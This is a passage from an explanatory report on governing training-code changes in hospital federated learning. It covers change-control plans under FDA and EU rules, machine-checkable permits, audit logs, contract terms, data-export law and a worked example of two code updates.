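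If the developer and the sites agree on rules for changes in advance, the developer knows which changes will take an hour and which will take a month. The sites review the rules once, and after that they review only the risky changes. A small hospital could pay for outside advice on the rules even if it could not afford advice on every version of the code. But nobody can foresee every change, and a developer under pressure may be tempted to describe a big change as a small one. An attacker can also read the rules to learn which changes get the least review.

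Agreement in advance is probably the best basis for most hospital federations, as long as only named people may send code and all new program code is still reviewed.

### Change plans for medical products

Regulators of medical AI have a similar problem, because a manufacturer may want to improve a product many times after its approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

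1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The method for developing, validating and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each. Other changes may still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

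The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule. After a substantial modification, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatic adaptation and gives a change of software architecture as an example of something that may require a new assessment. The exception thus covers something closer to a parameter update than a code update, so the FDA's plan is the better model for training code.

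The EU's rule is also still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in the technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The regulation also amended Article 43. The European Commission warns that its online text of the article doesn't yet include the amendments, so anyone relying on the exception should check the current law.

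Both regimes concern products on the market, not training code. A federation can borrow the idea of a plan, but a product's approval under either regime would not require a hospital to run a new training script.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no method for calculating in advance how far further training might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. Their study concerns general-purpose models, but they make the same point about deep learning as a whole. A federation's plan can therefore set limits for the code and its settings, but somebody still has to test the resulting model.

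### A change plan for training code

Adapted to training code, such a plan could sort changes into three categories. The time limits are only examples.

| Category | Conditions | Who approves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The value stays within an agreed range and the code is unchanged | The site's software | None needed |
| Correction | The code reads the same data, uses the same libraries, returns the same kinds of output and passes the agreed tests | Two shared reviewers from different organisations | 2 working days |
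| Extension | The code needs new data, a new library or a new output, or the model's type or purpose changes | Every site, after a new risk rating | 20 working days |

The developer can propose an update's category, but somebody else has to confirm it. The site's software can confirm a setting change by checking that the code's hash is the same and that the new value is within its allowed range. A person has to confirm a correction, because a program cannot reliably tell whether new code does only what the developer says.

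Ranges should be fixed, not relative to the latest value. If the plan let the developer double the learning rate (the step size) with each change, ten changes would multiply it by 1,024. Settings that affect running time also need limits. Ellrott and colleagues point out that the site pays for the computing, so outsiders could run up a large bill without accessing any data they shouldn't.

The number of changed lines is a poor measure of risk. A rule that approved corrections of fewer than ten lines without review would have allowed the malicious fifth line in the lung-scan project. Reviewers should read the whole corrected file with the changes marked, because a line that looks harmless can activate code elsewhere in the file.

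If a site doesn't answer in time, its silence should count as a refusal. Otherwise, sites with too few staff to review updates would accept the most unread code. The other sites could continue without that site after checking how its absence changes the mix of patients. A site should also be free to refuse a correction that the shared reviewers have approved.

### Permissions that a machine can check

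If each site writes its rules in its own format, a developer has to work out separately what each one allows. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, propose a common format that software can read and enforce. The group includes people from NVIDIA, Flower, Apheris and Inria, which develop several of the platforms that hospitals use. Their procedure has four steps:

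1. The hospital writes a policy that specifies what evidence a researcher has to provide, such as signatures from particular people.
2. The researcher collects the evidence.
3. A program called the policy engine checks it and issues a "capability package", which is a digital permit for a particular operation.
4. A "guardian", the program that controls access to the data, checks that the permit comes from the right policy and allows the operation.

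The guardian doesn't need to interpret the policy, so the hospital can change its rules without reconfiguring the guardian. In a federation with many sites, this would remove one cause of delay.

In the blueprint's federated example, a hospital allows only algorithms it has already evaluated. It accepts federated averaging but not the version in which sites send a result after every training step, because that version reveals more about the data. It also requires at least one other hospital to take part. A trusted third party reads the research proposal, and software checks the algorithm, its settings and the number of participants. The researcher can then use the same permit for several runs and adjust the settings between them.

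Kassem and colleagues also describe how the hospital could accept a customised algorithm if a third-party auditor or an automatic code check finds it secure. An automatic check alone would be weak protection against a well-hidden leak, so a hospital could require both. It could also demand a simulated privacy attack and reject the model if the attack succeeds.

A reusable permit is risky when the code is custom. The permit should contain the hash of the audited version, or the developer could change the algorithm after the audit and run it under the same permit. It should also expire soon, because a guardian that checks only who issued the permit would still accept it after the hospital withdrew its consent.

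The policy engine also needs protection, because whoever controls it can issue permits. Kassem and colleagues suggest running it in TEEs and recording its decisions on a distributed ledger, a record with copies held by many parties. They present no test of the complete system. A group of six hospitals could probably get most of the benefit from a signed policy file at each site, without a ledger.

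### Emergencies and withdrawn approval

Anyone affected should be able to stop code at once, but starting new code should always require approval. FLARE's sample policy already lets an Org Admin shut down the software at their own site and a Lead manage their own jobs. A federation can also stop training automatically. Ellrott and colleagues recommend measuring the model's performance for each site and patient group, and halting the averaging if the differences exceed a limit. This check might have caught the scanner fault in the lung-scan project.

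Once training has stopped, a correction is usually less urgent, because the fault is no longer damaging the model. A security hole in the platform can still be urgent, because an intruder may be able to use it while no training is running. In such cases, one reviewer could approve a fix to run for 48 hours, after which it would stop unless the other reviewer had also approved it.

The federation also has to decide what to do with a model that faulty code has already damaged. Ellrott and colleagues advise it to plan how to return to an earlier version and to test this in advance. Suppose a faulty code update arrives at round 420, somebody notices at round 610, and the server saves the model every 50 rounds. The developer must return to round 400 and repeat 210 rounds, which takes 42 hours at 12 minutes each. If the server had also saved the model just before the code update, the developer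 would repeat 20 fewer rounds. More importantly, the developer would have an exact copy of the last model without the fault.

A site can withdraw its approval of some code by deleting the code's hash from its list, but this may not stop a job that is already running. FLARE's sample handler, for instance, doesn't check the hash again once the job has started, so the administrator has to stop the job as well. The administrator should also tell the other sites why, since they may be running the same file.

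If a patient withdraws consent or a hospital leaves the federation, the site cannot take back parameter updates it has already sent. The federation may have to remove the patient's or hospital's influence from the model, a process called unlearning. Ellrott and colleagues want the parties to agree beforehand on what triggers unlearning and which method they will use.

### Audit logs

To investigate a leak or a fault, the federation needs to know which code ran where. For every code update, the log should record the sender, the hash, the category, the test results, the approvers, and when each site started and stopped using it. The sites and the server could each keep a copy of the log, so that nobody can edit the only one. The entries must not contain patient data, because the log would then carry that data out of the hospital.

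Ellrott and colleagues suggest regularly comparing the logs with the project descriptions. This would expose a job that reads all of a hospital's records for a study of one rare cancer, but not one that hides scans in an update of normal size. If somebody later discovered the hidden scans, they could use the logs to identify which hospitals had run that version.

### Contract terms

Contracts have to cover what software cannot enforce. Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written federation agreement before training begins. It should include procedures for withdrawal and incidents, set response times for access requests, and specify who may see the code, the model and related information. The same agreement is the natural place for the change plan. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, add that the partners should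 agree on where code runs, what they deploy and how they authorise it.

The contract has to bar the sites from copying or passing on the developer's code, and bar the developer from trying to reconstruct patient records. It also has to let reviewers, and the specialists they consult, read the code, because otherwise the sites would be accepting it unseen.

Malpetti and colleagues report that partners typically regard the trained model as joint property. A company that only processes data for them doesn't automatically get a share. Ownership of the training code is a separate matter, because the developer usually wrote it before the project began. The contract should specify who owns a correction that a hospital's programmer contributes.

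Liability is harder to settle. Malpetti and colleagues describe a European pilot project in which the hospitals were jointly responsible for the data. The partners treated the results they exchanged as pseudonymised, not anonymous, which meant data-protection law still applied. Malpetti and colleagues therefore suggest a data-sharing agreement even when nobody intends to share records, partly to establish who is responsible after a breach.

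A federation with custom code could assign liability to whoever controlled the cause of the harm. The developer would be liable for what the code does as written, and a site for altering it or running the wrong version. A shared reviewer would be liable for carelessness, but only up to a fixed amount, because few people would review code for 100 hospitals if one mistake could ruin them. A small company may be unable to pay for the loss of thousands of patients' records, even if its contract requires it to, so the sites should also ask for proof of insurance.

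### Who may legally send code

A hospital may be barred from accepting code even from a developer it trusts. In the United States, a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts access by "countries of concern", including China, to bulk sensitive data about Americans. According to Bottomly and colleagues, the rule covers human genomic data and applies to organisations in those countries, people who work for them, and anyone who lives there.

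Bottomly and colleagues see a risk that a language model that has memorised the records could reveal them to someone the rule excludes, even though the records stay at the hospital. Custom code adds to this risk because it lets the Lead choose a model with enough capacity to memorise them.

FLARE's conditions don't cover this situation, because the software has no information about where a person lives. A Lead who moves abroad or takes a second job keeps the same certificate. The federation should check residence and employment when it grants a role and repeat the check at intervals. The checks should include everyone who receives the model, the logs or individual parameter updates. The federation also needs legal advice on the amounts of data the rule covers and on any exemptions.

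The European Health Data Space (EHDS), the EU's system for sharing health records across borders, will restrict where the code runs. Once its rules on research use apply, approved researchers will have to work with patient-level records inside a secure processing environment. Only people named in the permit may access it, and they may take out only results that contain no personal data. Malpetti and colleagues describe the general approach, already common in research, as code going in and vetted results coming out.

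This could complicate federated learning. According to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, the EHDS is testing a federated model. But if the authorities regard parameter updates as personal data, as the partners in the pilot project did, the updates may not be allowed to leave without further protection. Checking each one by hand would mean 6,000 checks for six hospitals over 1,000 rounds. A federation under these rules would need either an automatic check that the authorities accept or enough noise in the updates to make them anonymous.

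### Two updates from request to run

Suppose six hospitals are using de-identified clinical records to train the XGBoost model from the OHSU paper's first case. The developer wants to lower the learning rate, which determines how much each new decision tree changes the model. A month later, the developer wants to add a data loader, a program that reads genomic records and prepares them for training.

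| Step | Learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 | Loader for genomic records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A named developer submits the new value | A named developer submits the code, a list of the genomic fields it reads and the test results |
| Category | Setting: the code is unchanged and the value lies within the agreed range of 0.01 to 0.3 | Extension: the code reads new data |
| Risk rating | Low for data and model | High for data, low for the model |
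| Documents | None beyond the request | Evidence on memorisation and attacks, role qualification document, `authorization.json` |
| Legal check | None | Whether patients' consent and the ethics approval cover genomic data, and who will have access |
| Test | Automatic trial on artificial data | Trial on artificial genomic records, then a code review |
| Approval | Each site's software | Each hospital |
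| Run | The same day | When the hospital has approved it, within 20 working days |
| Log entry | Old and new value, time | Hashes, reviewers, approvals, versions of the code and data |

To let a new learning rate through this quickly, the hospitals need a check that compares each setting with its allowed range. FLARE's sample handler hashes the whole configuration file, so it would reject the new value as unapproved. A lower learning rate also usually requires more trees. The plan should limit their number too, because a larger model takes longer to train and can memorise more of the training data.

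The developer should set up the genomic work as a separate study. If one hospital refuses, it can stay in the original project, whose data the loader cannot access. At the other five, the administrators give the named developer the `byoc` right and add the hash of the approved job to their lists. They attach only the genomic fields the developer listed, so that a mistake in the loader cannot expose the rest.

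Once the loader is running, some changes to it don't need the full 20 days. For example, if the loader matches the records against an outdated version of the reference genome, the fix counts as a correction. The two shared reviewers can approve it within two working days, and the hospitals don't have to repeat the risk rating.
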